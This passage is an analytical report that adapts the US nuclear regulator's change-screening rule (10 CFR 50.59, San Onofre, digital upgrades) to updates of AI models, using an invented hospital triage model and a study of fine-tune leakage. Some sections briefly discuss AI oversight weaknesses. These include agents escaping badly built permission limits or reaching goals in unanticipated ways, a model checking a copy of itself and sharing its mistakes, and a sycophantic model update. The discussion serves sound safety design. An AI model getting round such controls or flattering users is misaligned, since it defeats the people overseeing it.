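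The NRC's condition about detection also matters here. Suppose the candidate adds a short reason to each class, and the reasons are so convincing that nurses stop checking the routine queue for misplaced emergencies. The model's error is still a wrong class, but the old analysis no longer covers it, because that analysis relied on nurses finding the message.

### Putting a number on "more than minimal"

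The old rule required approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". To avoid this, companies had to prove that no increase was possible, even when they had no reason to expect one. The 1999 wording, "more than a minimal increase", allows some small increases without approval, and the NRC defined "minimal" numerically for radiation doses.

It had first considered a flat allowance of 0.5 rem (a unit of radiation dose), as well as a scale of percentages. The final version uses a share of the margin that remains. If $D_{\text{old}}$ is the dose calculated before the change, $D_{\text{new}}$ the dose after it and $L$ the regulatory limit, the increase is minimal only if

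$$D_{\text{new}} - D_{\text{old}} \le 0.1 \times (L - D_{\text{old}})$$

In one of the NRC's examples, the calculated dose to control room staff after a major loss of coolant is 4 rem, and the limit is 5 rem. A change to the ventilation would raise the dose to 4.5 rem. The company may use a tenth of the remaining 1 rem margin, or 0.1 rem, without approval. The proposed increase is 0.5 rem, so the company needs an amendment even though the new dose would still be within the limit.

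The allowance is larger when the plant is further from the limit. In another example, the calculated thyroid dose to a person at the site boundary after a fuel handling accident is 50 rem, against a limit of 300 rem. Ten percent of the remaining 250 rem is 25 rem, so a 20 rem increase, to 70 rem, is minimal. The new dose also meets the requirement to stay within a lower guideline of 75 rem for that accident. An increase from 25 to 65 rem would satisfy the guideline but fail the 10 percent test, because the increase of 40 rem is more than 27.5 rem, which is 10 percent of the remaining 275.

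The choice of 10 percent was partly a matter of convenience. An advisory committee told the NRC in 1999 that the figure lacked sufficient justification, although staff and industry both supported it. Repeated changes also add up. If the control room dose starts at 4 rem and ten successive changes each use the full 10 percent of the margin left by the one before, the remaining margin shrinks to

$$1 \times 0.9^{10} = 0.349 \text{ rem}$$

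The dose is then about 4.65 rem, even though a single change that raised it to 4.5 rem would have needed approval. The NRC recognised this danger in 1998 and relied on companies to reveal it by updating the safety report accurately and reporting the effects of their changes.

The hospital could use the same formula, but applying it would be harder. Suppose its full review allowed the model to place at most 5 percent of emergencies in a lower class, and the incumbent misplaces 2 percent. The remaining margin is 3 percentage points, so an increase of up to 0.3 points, a tenth of that margin, counts as minimal. A candidate that misplaces 2.2 percent would pass, and one that misplaces 2.5 percent would go to full review.

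A reactor company can calculate a dose by an agreed method, but the hospital has to estimate an error rate from examples. To estimate the candidate's rate to within 0.3 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, it needs about 8,400 messages that nurses have confirmed as emergencies. At 500 emergencies a week, collecting them would take nearly four months. The 10 percent test is therefore too fine for routine updates unless the hospital has a large stored collection of confirmed emergencies or a more efficient way to compare two models.

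The NRC set no comparable number for criteria (i) and (ii). A company may judge qualitatively whether an accident or malfunction has become more likely, and may disregard a change too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the estimate. Some commenters wanted to use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often chains of failures would lead to severe damage. In 1999 the NRC replied that this would require more fundamental changes to the rule.

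According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*, an NRC guide effective from 11 June 2026 endorses NEI 22-05, a risk-informed industry method that companies may use in place of the section 50.59 criteria, subject to some clarifications. An AI operator would struggle to use this method because a risk assessment needs failure rates for each component, and a model's failure rate on unusual inputs is usually unknown.

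### San Onofre

San Onofre stood on the Californian coast between Los Angeles and San Diego. Its Units 2 and 3 began commercial operation in 1983 and 1984. Each had two steam generators, large heat exchangers in which hot water from the reactor passes through thousands of thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water around them. The tube walls also keep the reactor's radioactive water out of the steam that drives the turbines.

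By the early 2000s the original steam generators were wearing out, and the operator, Southern California Edison, expected them to fail before the plant's licences ended in 2022. It planned to replace them at a cost of about $680 million and chose Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to make the new generators. In June 2006 Edison told the NRC that it intended to install them under section 50.59.

The new generators had the same height and upper diameter as the old ones, but they were 23.6 tons heavier and had 9,727 tubes each instead of 9,350, made of a different alloy. Edison's briefing also listed an improved design for the bars that limit vibration. Some industry and press statements called the new generators "like-for-like", but Edison did not treat them as identical parts and carried out the full evaluation. It concluded that the replacement itself needed no licence amendment. Edison did need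 approval for related changes to the technical specifications for tube inspection and repair and for peak pressure in the containment building after an accident.

Edison replaced the generators in Unit 2 in 2010 and in Unit 3 in 2011. On 31 January 2012, a Unit 3 generator began to leak radioactive water into the steam side. The leak was small, but it grew quickly enough that the operators shut the reactor down. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) gives the estimated dose to a member of the public as 0.00005 millirem, against an annual limit of 100 millirem.

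Inspectors found that over 100 tubes in Unit 3 had worn against one another at the top, where each tube bends into a U. This was a more serious problem than the leak. Eight tubes failed pressure tests, which meant they could have failed in some accidents. Unit 2 was already shut down for refuelling, and inspectors found similar wear on two tubes there after further tests. The generators in both units were still in their first operating cycle.

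A design error had made the flow conditions inside the generators more severe than Edison and Mitsubishi expected. Together with other factors, the flow made the bends vibrate in the plane of the U until neighbouring tubes touched. Engineers call this in-plane fluid-elastic instability. In October 2012 Edison proposed to run Unit 2 at no more than 70 percent power for up to 150 days and then inspect the tubes again. The NRC was still reviewing Edison's plans when the company announced on 7 June 2013 that it would close both units permanently.

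### Would an NRC review have found the flaw?

Congress and public interest groups criticised Edison's use of section 50.59, asking how a company could replace such large components without a licence amendment. Replacing steam generators this way was normal practice. Of the 65 US plants with steam generators, 53 had replaced them under the rule since 1989, while six replacements had followed an amendment.

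Dapas and colleagues, who wrote for the NRC's staff, concluded that the rule had not caused the failure and did not need to change. They wrote that section 50.59 sets a threshold for seeking approval and does not replace verifying a design. A separate regulation requires companies to have designs checked by people other than the original designers before applying section 50.59. Nobody had recognised the design error when Edison wrote its evaluation, so the evaluation could not account for it. The NRC cited Edison for failing to verify the design of the generators, although another company had made them.

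The NRC Office of the Inspector General was more critical of the regulator. In 2009 an NRC team had inspected a sample of 35 items at San Onofre, including the Unit 2 steam generator evaluation, and found nothing wrong. NRC experts who read the same evaluation after the plant had shut down found conclusions that lacked enough support. At least 14 calculation methods in the safety report had also changed with the new generators, but Edison's screening did not include them. The Inspector General called the 2009 inspection a missed opportunity and found no assurance that the team had been right to accept Edison's conclusion. The lead inspector for that evaluation said he might have looked further into parts of it with the experience he had since gained.

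NRC officials disagreed about whether Edison should have asked for an amendment. A former deputy head of the regional office believed that it should have, and that the NRC would not have approved the design because it was fundamentally flawed. His successor and the leader of the 2012 inspection thought no amendment was necessary, though both accepted that their sampling could have missed something. The acting director of the office responsible for reactor regulation said he could not tell, because the record might have gaps.

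The staff's account better explains why the evaluation failed. If engineers calculate that the tubes will not vibrate, a conscientious evaluator will record no increase in the likelihood of a malfunction. More thorough paperwork would have met the rule better, but it would not have corrected the calculations. The claim that a licence review would have caught the error rests mainly on the opinion of one official who already knew that the generators had failed.

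Even so, because of the evaluation's conclusion, no NRC specialists examined the generators in an amendment review, which would have given different engineers a chance to question the calculations. The staff partly accepted this point. They left the rule unchanged but began updating inspection procedures to identify major modifications that technical experts might need to examine before operation.

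That is a useful second trigger for a full review because it depends on the size and complexity of a change rather than on predictions about its effects. The hospital could likewise send every new base model to specialists, even when the screening form shows nothing of concern.

Dapas and colleagues found that the safety report gave reviewers little detail on the design characteristics and acceptance criteria of the steam generator components, because vendors generally treat such information as proprietary. Customers of closed AI models are in a similar position when they have only a release note.

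### Comparing a method with the wrong version

The San Onofre inquiry also found a fault in NEI 96-07's guidance on criterion (viii). The criterion lets a company change part of a calculation method without approval if the results are "conservative or essentially the same" as those from the method in the safety report. One sentence in the guidance instead allowed a comparison with the method's previous revision, or with another method that the NRC had accepted.

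To see why this matters, suppose a company revises its program for calculating stress in a pipe five times, and each revision gives a figure 2 percent lower than the last. If the company regards 2 percent as essentially the same, every revision passes when compared with its predecessor. The fifth revision gives

$$0.98^5 = 0.904$$

of the original figure. The calculated stress has fallen by almost 10 percent, although nothing about the pipe has changed. A comparison with the safety report would have revealed this. Unlike the drift in the hospital's decisions, this drift affects the method of measurement, so it could conceal a real deterioration in the equipment.

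Edison's evaluations quoted the misleading sentence. Dapas and colleagues did not think the sentence had caused the evaluation's shortcomings, or that a correct comparison would have exposed the design flaw. They still planned to issue a notice to the industry and add an exception to the NRC's endorsement of the handbook. The NRC has since issued a revised guide that clarifies the misleading statements.

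Edison also misclassified a change of structural analysis software. It treated replacing ANSYS with ABAQUS as an adjustment to an existing method, but the NRC considered it a switch to a different method. A company may make such a switch without an amendment only if the NRC has already approved the new method "for the intended application". The NRC rated the violation minor because it saw no reasonable likelihood that the switch would have required its approval. The Inspector General objected that the NRC had relied on approvals for similar applications at other plants, although the rule refers to the intended application.

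AI operators often change how they measure their models, by adding test cases or using a new model to grade the answers. If the hospital replaced its grading model in the same week as its sorting model, a better score could come from either change. The hospital should keep the old test until it has run both the current and candidate sorting models on it, and should run both on the new test as well.

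### Effects that nobody has recognised

At San Onofre, the evaluators worked from an incorrect prediction of how the steam generators would behave. In a screen, evaluators can only judge effects that someone has already recognised. This limitation matters more for an AI model, since nobody can trace in advance what a change to its weights will affect.

An engineer could in good faith answer no to all eight of the hospital's questions about the repeat-prescription fine-tune, and the form would not show that, as a side effect, the updated model had downgraded an emergency. Adding questions would not help much if the engineer answered them from the same description of the update.

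Nuclear practice suggests a partial remedy. Reactor companies are supposed to finish their engineering studies before they apply section 50.59, so that their answers rest on evidence. Likewise, the hospital should run its stored messages through every candidate, even those that look harmless, before anyone fills in the form. If the test shows that 12 emergencies have moved to a lower class, the engineer will have to explain why. The test will still miss effects on messages unlike any in the stored set.

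Operators should also watch for changes designed to pass the screen. Some members of the public suspected that Edison had designed its generators to avoid a licence amendment. Dapas and colleagues concluded that doing so would be acceptable, and NEI 96-07 expressly allows a company to redesign a change so that it no longer needs approval. This is reasonable if the redesign makes the change safer or smaller. However, an AI team could pass a screen by describing an update more narrowly, or by splitting it into parts that each seem minor, without changing its overall effect.

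The hardest choice is how to handle a change when the company doesn't know whether it could cause a new kind of failure. Before 1999, a company needed NRC approval if it could not rule out a new type of accident or malfunction. Under the present rule, it needs approval only if it can reasonably conclude that the change creates such a possibility. The NRC had good reasons to relax the standard, since companies had long experience with their plants and the old wording required its staff to review many trivial changes. Operators of AI models have much less reason to be reassured by the absence of a known problem.

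The hospital could use both standards. For a change whose effects an engineer can trace, such as a new word on the alarm's list, it could require a full review only when there is a reason to expect trouble. For a change to the model's weights, it could require a full review unless there is good evidence that nothing important has changed. If ten of its 40 yearly changes affect the weights, its one review team can examine all ten in full. A company that updates its weights every day could not review every update in full and would need evidence that takes less work to gather.

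## Screening when failure modes cannot be listed

A reactor company can list the ways a replacement valve might fail (sticking open, sticking shut or leaking), but nobody can do the same for a complicated computer program. The US nuclear industry has worked on this problem since at least the early 1990s, when companies began replacing obsolete analogue controls with digital ones and had to apply the criteria of section 50.59 to equipment that might contain undetected mistakes.

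Some of those criteria concern whether a malfunction or an accident becomes more likely. Engineers can estimate a relay's failure rate from past breakdowns. For software, *Guideline on Licensing Digital Upgrades* (2002), by the Nuclear Energy Institute and the Electric Power Research Institute, states that "there is no consensus method for determining the likelihood of malfunction". Software fails when it encounters a situation that its designers handled wrongly, rather than by wearing out, and nobody can count how many such situations remain. The guideline adds that most problems with digital systems arise in specifying the system, so a program can meet its specification and still do the wrong thing.

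A plant installs two or more sets of important equipment so that one can fail safely. If every set runs the same software, one mistake in it can disable them all, which engineers call a common-cause failure. NEI and EPRI expected high-quality software to cause such failures far less often than a single component breaks down, but they acknowledged that this estimate was more uncertain than for hardware.

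### A judgement in place of a failure rate

The NRC endorsed the 2002 guideline, but its inspectors later found that companies applied it inconsistently. The NRC's *Clarification on Endorsement of Nuclear Energy Institute Guidance in Designing Digital Upgrades* (2018), a supplement to the notice RIS 2002-22, explains how a company can justify a digital change without a failure rate. The company writes a qualitative assessment based on the equipment's design features, the quality of the development process and operating experience.

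Useful design features include self-tests, backups within the device and software simple enough to test thoroughly. Evidence about the process covers the standards the developers followed and how they checked their work. Operating experience is the record of the same kind of hardware and software in similar use. Strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For example, thorough testing of a simple device and an analysis of the states the tests did not reach can together help compensate for a short service record.

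The company assesses the likelihood of failure as either "sufficiently low" or not. To be sufficiently low, it must be much lower than the likelihood of failures the plant's safety report covers, such as the breakdown of a single component. It must also be comparable to the likelihood of common-cause failures the report leaves out, such as design flaws and calibration errors. If the likelihood is sufficiently low, the company need not consider the effects of the failure, and the change passes four of the eight criteria at once.

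Whether a change needs approval can depend on one judgement about whether a common failure is unlikely enough. NEI's *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020) gives two examples. In one, a plant installs identical software in the controls of two feedwater pumps. In the other, it does the same for two chillers that cool the control room. The assessment finds the likelihood of failure sufficiently low for the pumps but not for the chillers, so only the chiller change needs approval. For the details of both judgements, the examples refer to an imaginary "design change package X". When a member of the public asked what data showed that the likelihood of a common failure was low enough, the NRC (2020) replied, in a draft response to comments, that it depends on the case and referred to the 2018 supplement.

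The NRC did not intend the supplement to cover replacing the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down, or the system that starts the emergency equipment. It also excluded changes to the internal logic of both systems, such as the voting that combines signals from several sensors. A company may still propose digital versions of these systems, but it cannot rely on the supplement to avoid a licence amendment. The NRC thought companies could probably make smaller changes without approval, such as installing digital relays, recorders and chiller controls.

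### The dispute over a "different result"

When the likelihood of failure is not sufficiently low, the company has to determine whether the failure could have a different result from those in the safety report. Appendix D of NEI 96-07, NEI's 2020 guidance, sets out six steps for this. The company identifies the functions the change affects and picks out those that matter to the plant's safety. If the effect of a failure on them is not obvious, it does a new failure analysis. It then checks whether the plant would still perform those functions, finds the earlier evaluations that depend on them, and compares the old results with the new ones.

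Whether a result counts as new depends on the level at which the company looks for it. In one of NEI's examples, a fault in the old analogue controls could close only one of four feedwater valves, whereas a software fault could close all four. That is a new result at the level of the valves. But the plant's analysis of a loss of feedwater had already assumed that all four would close, so the result for the plant is the same.

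In another example, the software could open all four valves, where the earlier analysis assumed one. The company reruns the analysis and looks at a ratio that measures how far the fuel is from conditions in which steam would interfere with its cooling. The ratio falls from 1.42 to 1.33, but the minimum is 1.30, so NEI concludes that the result is not different. The change has nevertheless used up three-quarters of the margin:

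$$\frac{1.42 - 1.33}{1.42 - 1.30} = 0.75$$

The NRC's test for radiation doses allows a change to use only a tenth of the remaining margin without approval.

NEI argued that a "different result" should mean a different result of a safety analysis. Otherwise, it said, companies would not know which results to compare and would apply the rule unevenly. NRC staff objected that the rule refers to the whole safety report. The NRC (2019) proposed, in wording drafted for a public meeting, that malfunctions described anywhere in the report count, including in descriptions of how a system withstands a single failure.

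The disagreement was sharpest where no earlier analysis existed. Suppose a plant installs the same new software on all its area radiation monitors, and an error in it silences them all. No safety analysis relies on these monitors. On one reading of an earlier version of Appendix D, the failure could not produce a different result, because there was no earlier result to compare it with. The NRC's 2019 draft guide called this reasoning "not adequate to meet 10 CFR 50.59". NEI revised the appendix, and in its example the company now checks the monitors against the regulation that requires them.

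The dispute ended in a compromise. NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, Tests, and Experiments"* (2020) endorses a May 2020 version of Appendix D with a two-part test. A malfunction has a different result if it invalidates a basic assumption of the earlier evaluation, such as the assumption that one failure cannot disable both backups. It also has a different result if the plant would no longer meet every acceptance criterion in the earlier safety analysis. NEI won the use of acceptance criteria, but a company can take them only from its safety report or that report's supporting documents.

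The NRC's objection applies well to AI, because a new model can often do things that its predecessor could not. If a candidate at the invented hospital started adding treatment advice to its answers, the last full review would contain no analysis of bad advice, which would be a reason to hold a new one.

The nuclear rules suggest three strategies for a component whose failure modes nobody can list. An operator can argue that failure is unlikely, limit a failure's effects on the surrounding system, or keep the component out of the function.

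### Arguing that a model update is unlikely to fail

The evidence that supports a simple digital controller is mostly missing for a new version of a hosted model.

| Evidence | Simple digital controller | New checkpoint of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Design features | Few inputs and well-understood states | Too many possible inputs to test or analyse |
| Development process | Recognised standards and documented checks | Standards still developing; the provider may disclose little |
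| Operating experience | Service with the same program in similar conditions | None with the new weights |

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by a safety consultancy for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains why the gaps are hard to fill. If engineers could state the right output for every input, they could probably write an ordinary program to produce it. They use AI for tasks they cannot specify this fully, which means they also cannot identify every possible failure.

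Updates make a model's failure modes even harder to list. Engineers correct errors in a model by changing its data or its training. According to Adelard, nobody can predict the effect of such a change in any but the simplest models, and the change affects the response to every input, so it is likely to introduce new errors. Developers therefore have to repeat all their tests even when they meant to correct only one weakness. This argument is based on how training works and does not establish how often updates do serious damage.

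The National Academies' 2025 report noted that testing is the main check on a learned model, and that testing relies on the model responding smoothly between tested inputs. Adelard doubts that learned models do this, because their output can change abruptly between similar inputs. It says that in many cases no amount of testing is likely to give as much confidence as engineers expect for conventional software. Learned models also need retraining, so an operator cannot simply keep the version it has tested most.

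A provider may have millions of conversations with the previous version of a model, but these are weak evidence about the new weights. The NRC accepts experience with other equipment only if its architecture, design conditions and modes of operation are "substantially similar". Two checkpoints can have the same architecture in the AI sense, with the same layers and the same number of weights. But the NRC counts the application program as part of a system's architecture, and in a language model the weights perform most of that program's function. A new checkpoint is therefore closer to a new program on the same computer. Two good years with the old checkpoint are evidence mainly about the servers, the word-based alarm and the nurses' procedures. An update can change a model's behavior even when the name stays the same, as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did.

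Some experience does carry over if the operator measures how often the two versions agree. The candidate can be wrong only where the incumbent was wrong or where the two disagree. If $e$ is the incumbent's error rate and $d$ is the share of messages on which they disagree, then

$$\text{candidate's error rate} \le e + d$$

Suppose two years of records show that the incumbent puts 2 percent of emergencies in a lower class, and the candidate disagrees with it on 1 percent of emergencies. The candidate then puts at most 3 percent of emergencies in a lower class, as long as the messages used to measure disagreement resemble future ones. The hospital can measure disagreement without asking nurses to label messages.

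The limit is far less useful for rare errors. If the incumbent makes a particular fatal mistake once in 10,000 emergencies, or 0.01 percent of the time, then with the same 1 percent disagreement the candidate could make it up to 1.01 percent of the time, about 100 times as often. The candidate may be no worse than the incumbent, but the old record cannot show this. Long experience is most valuable for revealing rare failures, and an update is most likely to make that part of the record obsolete.

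In the 2002 guideline, NEI and EPRI leave failures caused by design errors out of the evaluation, because they assume that control of the design process should keep such failures rare. Weights do not wear out or corrode, so almost every wrong answer from a properly running model comes from how its developers trained or specified it. Copying the guideline's assumption would be particularly dangerous, because the hospital would exclude most of what it needs to examine.

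### Whether a learned model has failure modes

The NRC's supplement suggests that a company compare the failure modes of the new equipment with those of the equipment it replaces. For a pump, that means a table with rows such as "fails to start" and "runs too fast". Engineers disagree about whether anyone could draw up such a table for a learned model.

Adelard calls the notion of a fault inside an AI component contestable, because the model's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from an engineer designing each part. When the hospital's model sorts "my chest feels tight since the new tablets" as routine, it has calculated exactly what its weights imply, and no part of it has broken. Adelard therefore prefers the word "error" for any behaviour that does not meet the design intent.

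Models do, however, go wrong in some recognised patterns. Language models, for example, invent plausible facts. A list of known patterns helps an operator choose tests, but the operator cannot assume the list is complete. Adelard warns of "new and potentially surprising failure modes" in AI, and the next update may add a pattern that nobody has seen.

The hospital can look at what a wrong answer does to the surrounding system and leave the cause open, so it does not have to settle this argument. This works only if the possible effects are easier to list than the causes.

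### A model with four possible answers

Failure modes are easier to list for the sorting model. It puts each message in one of four classes, and each class can be mistaken for any of the other three, so there are 12 kinds of wrong result. Six of them delay a patient, and the other six move a message ahead of more urgent ones. The causes can range from a new drug name to sarcasm, but every cause leads to one of those 12 results.

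Ordinary software has to enforce this limit, because a language model can write any text. The hospital adds a few lines of code that accept only the four class names. If the model writes anything else, or doesn't answer within 30 seconds, the code sends the case to the emergency queue. Engineers can inspect and test this code as they would any other conventional software. The code must also discard any explanation the model gives, since a persuasive one could mislead nurses in a way that is not on the list.

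Each of the 12 results covers a single message, but an update could misplace hundreds of messages in a day, much as a software fault could close four valves when the old controls could close only one. The hospital should assume the worst case, as in the loss-of-feedwater analysis. If the model puts every message in the emergency queue, nurses are back to reading messages in order of arrival. If it puts every emergency in the routine queue, patients depend on the word-based alarm and any other safeguards the hospital has arranged.

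For instance, the hospital could require a nurse to glance at every message within four hours, whatever its class. At ten seconds a message, 10,000 messages a week would take about 28 hours of nursing time. If the nurses follow the rule and recognise emergencies when they see them, no update to the model could leave one unnoticed for more than four hours. Adelard warns that human supervision works only if people can tell when to intervene and do so in time. Nurses who find nothing wrong for months may start to skim.

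With the results limited, the hospital knows how bad a failure can get. But a four-hour wait could still be fatal for someone having a heart attack, so the hospital still has to test how often the candidate puts emergencies in the wrong class. If an update leaves the four classes, the checking code, the alarm and the four-hour rule unchanged, reviewers can answer the screening question about different results from the earlier analysis and spend their time on the error rate. They can also bias the model towards higher urgency, since a missed emergency may kill a patient, while a false one takes up a nurse's time.

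### An agent with no list of results

Suppose the hospital instead wants an agent, a model that carries out tasks by using other software. The agent would answer patients' messages, book appointments, and write and run short programs to compile reports. Those programs could delete files, copy records or contact another computer, and the messages could contain any advice. The possible failures are too many to list, and a new checkpoint could fail in a way that no reviewer had imagined.

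Limiting an agent's permissions can make it possible to list the wrong results it could cause. The hospital might let the agent reply only to the patient who wrote, using one of 30 approved texts. It might also let the agent offer appointments from a set of free slots and run its programs on a computer that holds copies of the data and has no network connection. Reviewers could then examine each wrong result, such as the wrong approved text, an unsuitable appointment or an incorrect report, without knowing why the agent might cause it. The NRC's supplement lets a company make a similar argument for digital controls by counting features outside the new device, such as a mechanical stop that keeps a valve from moving too far.

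Besides restricting the recipients, the hospital has to limit the content of the agent's messages or have a nurse approve each one before it goes out. Otherwise, the agent can still tell the right patient to double a dose.

Permissions can also create risks in combination. An agent that can read patient records and send email can leak records, although neither permission is enough on its own. With ten permissions there are 45 pairs to consider, and an update that adds an eleventh brings ten more. A similar problem arises in an example from NEI, in which a plant moves the controls for its feedwater and its turbine valves into a single digital system. The safety report covers too much or too little feedwater, and turbine valves that are fully open or fully closed, but only as separate events. A fault in the shared system could cause a feedwater event and a valve event together. Nobody has analysed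 the four possible combinations, so the change needs approval.

The limits need testing whenever the weights change, even if the permissions stay the same. The current model may have stayed within a badly built restriction only because it never found the gap. Adelard notes that AI systems have often reached their goals in ways their developers did not anticipate. A more capable checkpoint may find more of these ways. Before approving a new checkpoint, the hospital should have people try to break the restrictions with its help. Reviewers should not count any limit that depends on the agent following a written instruction, because an update can change how the agent responds to instructions.

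### One update, every copy

In NEI's chiller example, the two chillers cool the control room, which also houses the electronics that start the emergency injection pumps. The plant's safety report assumes that only one chiller control system will fail. With identical software in both control systems, a single mistake in it could stop both chillers, overheat the electronics and disable both pumps, so having two of each would no longer ensure that one works.

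AI operators take a similar risk when they use one copy of a model to check another. Suppose the sorting model puts 2 percent of emergencies in a lower class, or ten of the 500 that arrive each week. The hospital adds a second copy with different instructions, which rereads the lower queues to look for missed emergencies. If $c$ is the share of the first copy's misses that the checker also misses, the number that get past both is

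$$500 \times 0.02 \times c$$

If the checker misses 2 percent of emergencies and its mistakes are independent of the first copy's, $c$ is 0.02 and one emergency gets past both about every five weeks. If the checker makes all the same mistakes as the first copy, $c$ is 1 and ten emergencies still get past each week. The hospital has to measure $c$ on messages that the first copy got wrong, and a value measured for one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

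A provider's update changes both copies of the model, the sorter and the checker, on the same day. If the new weights cause the sorter to misread messages about a certain drug, the checker may misread them too. The rate at which the two disagree could then stay low, and anyone monitoring that rate would miss the problem.

Different components give better protection, but two AI models may still share mistakes, even if they come from different companies, because they may have learned from much of the same text and may misread the same messages. Appendix D is therefore too optimistic about AI models when it says that different software in each backup removes this concern because one program's mistake cannot appear in the other. The word-based alarm is cruder than either model, but a model update cannot stop it from detecting "overdose". The hospital could also keep the checker on the old version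 while it updates the sorter, for as long as the provider keeps both available. The two versions may still share mistakes, but an update that introduces a new error in the sorter would not introduce it in the checker at the same time.

### Keeping the model out of a function

If an operator can neither show that failure is unlikely nor limit its results to something acceptable, it can give the job to something else. The European Commission's draft rule for drug makers would keep generative models out of critical applications. The NRC's supplement is less strict and only withholds an easier form of justification from the most important protection systems. Many proposed uses of AI in nuclear plants are in design and maintenance, where, as Adelard points out, it may be easier to verify the output before using it.

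The hospital has already made one such choice by keeping the model out of its alarm, so "chest pain" still pages a nurse whatever an update does to the model. This is the most dependable of the three strategies for dealing with updates, but a model might catch many emergencies that the alarm misses. Banning the model from urgent messages altogether could therefore harm patients more than its mistakes would.

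A ban can also become less effective without any change to the software. Adelard warns that people who overestimate an AI system may extend it to uses that nobody has assessed. If nurses stop reading the routine queue because the model has sorted it so well, the model becomes the only protection for patients whose messages do not trigger the alarm. Any errors in the next update will then matter more. The screening form should therefore also include a question about what staff now rely on the model to do, and somebody should check the answer by watching them work.

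## How fine-tunes and other updates change behaviour beyond their purpose

The hospital's screening form includes a question about what else a proposed update might affect. An engineer cannot answer it from the update's description if the update changes the model's weights, but reviewers can look at what similar updates did to other models.

### How far a narrow fine-tune reaches

In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) declared each update's scope before training, the scope being the set of inputs on which the update was supposed to change behaviour. They ran the model on the same questions before and after the update and calculated the leakage, the share of inputs outside the declared scope on which the decision changed. This needs no answer key because it only compares the two models' decisions with each other, so it also counts improvements outside the scope as leakage.

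The test set held 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, and a model's decision was the option letter it gave the highest probability. Most experiments fine-tuned two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, by training small add-on weights (LoRA) on 2,000 examples. The medical and legal updates used questions from those subjects. The "policy" update taught the models to file science and technology news under business.

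| Update | Questions in scope | Leakage, Qwen | Leakage, Llama | Share of all changes that fell in scope, Qwen / Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 18.4% | 9.9% | 15.9% | 33.5% / 25.2% |
| Legal | 11.1% | 9.5% | 15.6% | 24.0% / 22.3% |
| Policy | 8.9% | 21.8% | 30.5% | 9.7% / 7.6% |

Across these fine-tunes, only about 7 to 36 percent of the changed decisions were within the declared scope. Random variation explains little of the rest. When Usama and Qadir reran the unchanged models with the questions grouped differently, fewer than 1 percent of decisions changed.

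Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its model on messages about medicines, which make up 1,840 of the 10,000 messages it receives each week. If the update behaves like the medical update on Qwen, which changed 22.1 percent of decisions in scope, it would change about 407 decisions a week on messages about medicines and about 808 on all other messages.

An accuracy score would barely show this. The medical update raised Qwen's accuracy outside the scope by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7 percent of its out-of-scope answers switched between right and wrong. Similarly, ten published fine-tunes from other developers changed 6 to 14 percent of decisions but moved accuracy by at most 1.7 points. One of them, an adaptation to Russian, changed 14.1 percent of decisions on English questions.

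The policy update leaked the most because the models learned the wrong rule. In the training articles, business was always option C and science was always option D. Over 80 percent of the out-of-scope changes were switches to C on questions unrelated to news. Shuffling the options during training cut leakage to 7.9 percent on Qwen and 11.4 percent on Llama while preserving the intended change. The hospital's model could learn a similar wrong rule if the training forms always listed "routine" last.

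Usama and Qadir found that an update's description barely helped predict which out-of-scope decisions would change. They used a language model to classify whether each question fell within the update's described subject, and the classifications predicted the changes about as well as chance. For the medical and legal updates, the model's uncertainty before the update was a much better predictor. Decisions that were nearly tied changed 50 to 60 percent of the time, while the most confident ones changed less than 0.5 percent of the time. A pilot run with a quarter of the training steps also usually predicted the changes well.

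### Divergence from the incumbent

Leakage closely followed how far an update had shifted the model's probabilities outside the declared scope. Usama and Qadir measured this shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p_0(y)$ is the probability the incumbent gives to answer $y$, and $p_1(y)$ is the candidate's, then for one input

$$\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_1) = \sum_y p_0(y)\,\ln\frac{p_0(y)}{p_1(y)}$$

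The divergence is a sum over all possible answers. Each term is the logarithm of the ratio of the incumbent model's probability to the candidate's, multiplied by the incumbent's probability. The sum is zero if both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the candidate becomes less likely to give the answers that the incumbent was most likely to give.

Suppose the incumbent gives a message a 50 percent probability of being an emergency and 40 percent of being a same-day case. The candidate swaps those two numbers and leaves the other classes alone. The divergence is

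$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} = 0.022$$

and the message moves to a lower class. Usama and Qadir prove that a decision can change only if the divergence is at least $g^2/2$, where $g$ is the gap between the incumbent's two most probable answers. Here $g$ is 0.1, so a divergence of 0.005 could have been enough. If the incumbent had put emergency at 90 percent and same day at 6 percent, the minimum would be 0.35, and a shift of 0.022 could not have changed the decision.

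They trained 256 variants with several training methods on six models and ranked them by leakage and by average divergence on out-of-scope questions. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.94, where 1 would mean the same order. Some correlation was inevitable, since a decision cannot change unless the probabilities do, but such a close one across different kinds of training is useful because a developer can measure divergence on unlabelled inputs before any formal test. When divergence was measured on a separate set of unlabelled questions, its correlation with leakage was still 0.92, though it fell to 0.59 among variants that leaked less than 6 percent. Divergence can therefore help reject bad candidates early, but it ranks the good ones poorly. The hospital can calculate it only if its provider returns probabilities, and otherwise has to count changed decisions.

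The study is a preprint. Each update covered a single task with at most a few thousand examples, and the tests were mainly multiple-choice questions in one prompt format. Leakage persisted across the tested range of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. At 72 billion, it was still about 7 percent for the medical update and 14 percent for the policy update. The study's method for reducing leakage during training and certifying the result applies only to outputs that resemble decisions. On open-ended chat, as judged by another model, the fine-tunes changed the substance of 40 to 51 percent of responses, while grouping requests differently changed 11 to 21 percent even when the model had not been updated.

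Tests for unintended changes should use the same format as the real task. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning showed only 3.4 percent leakage on multiple-choice questions, but it gave substantively different answers to 36.3 percent of short factual questions, compared with 5.9 percent when the unchanged model was rerun. A hospital that used multiple-choice questions to check an agent's written replies could miss most of the change.

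### Edits to single facts

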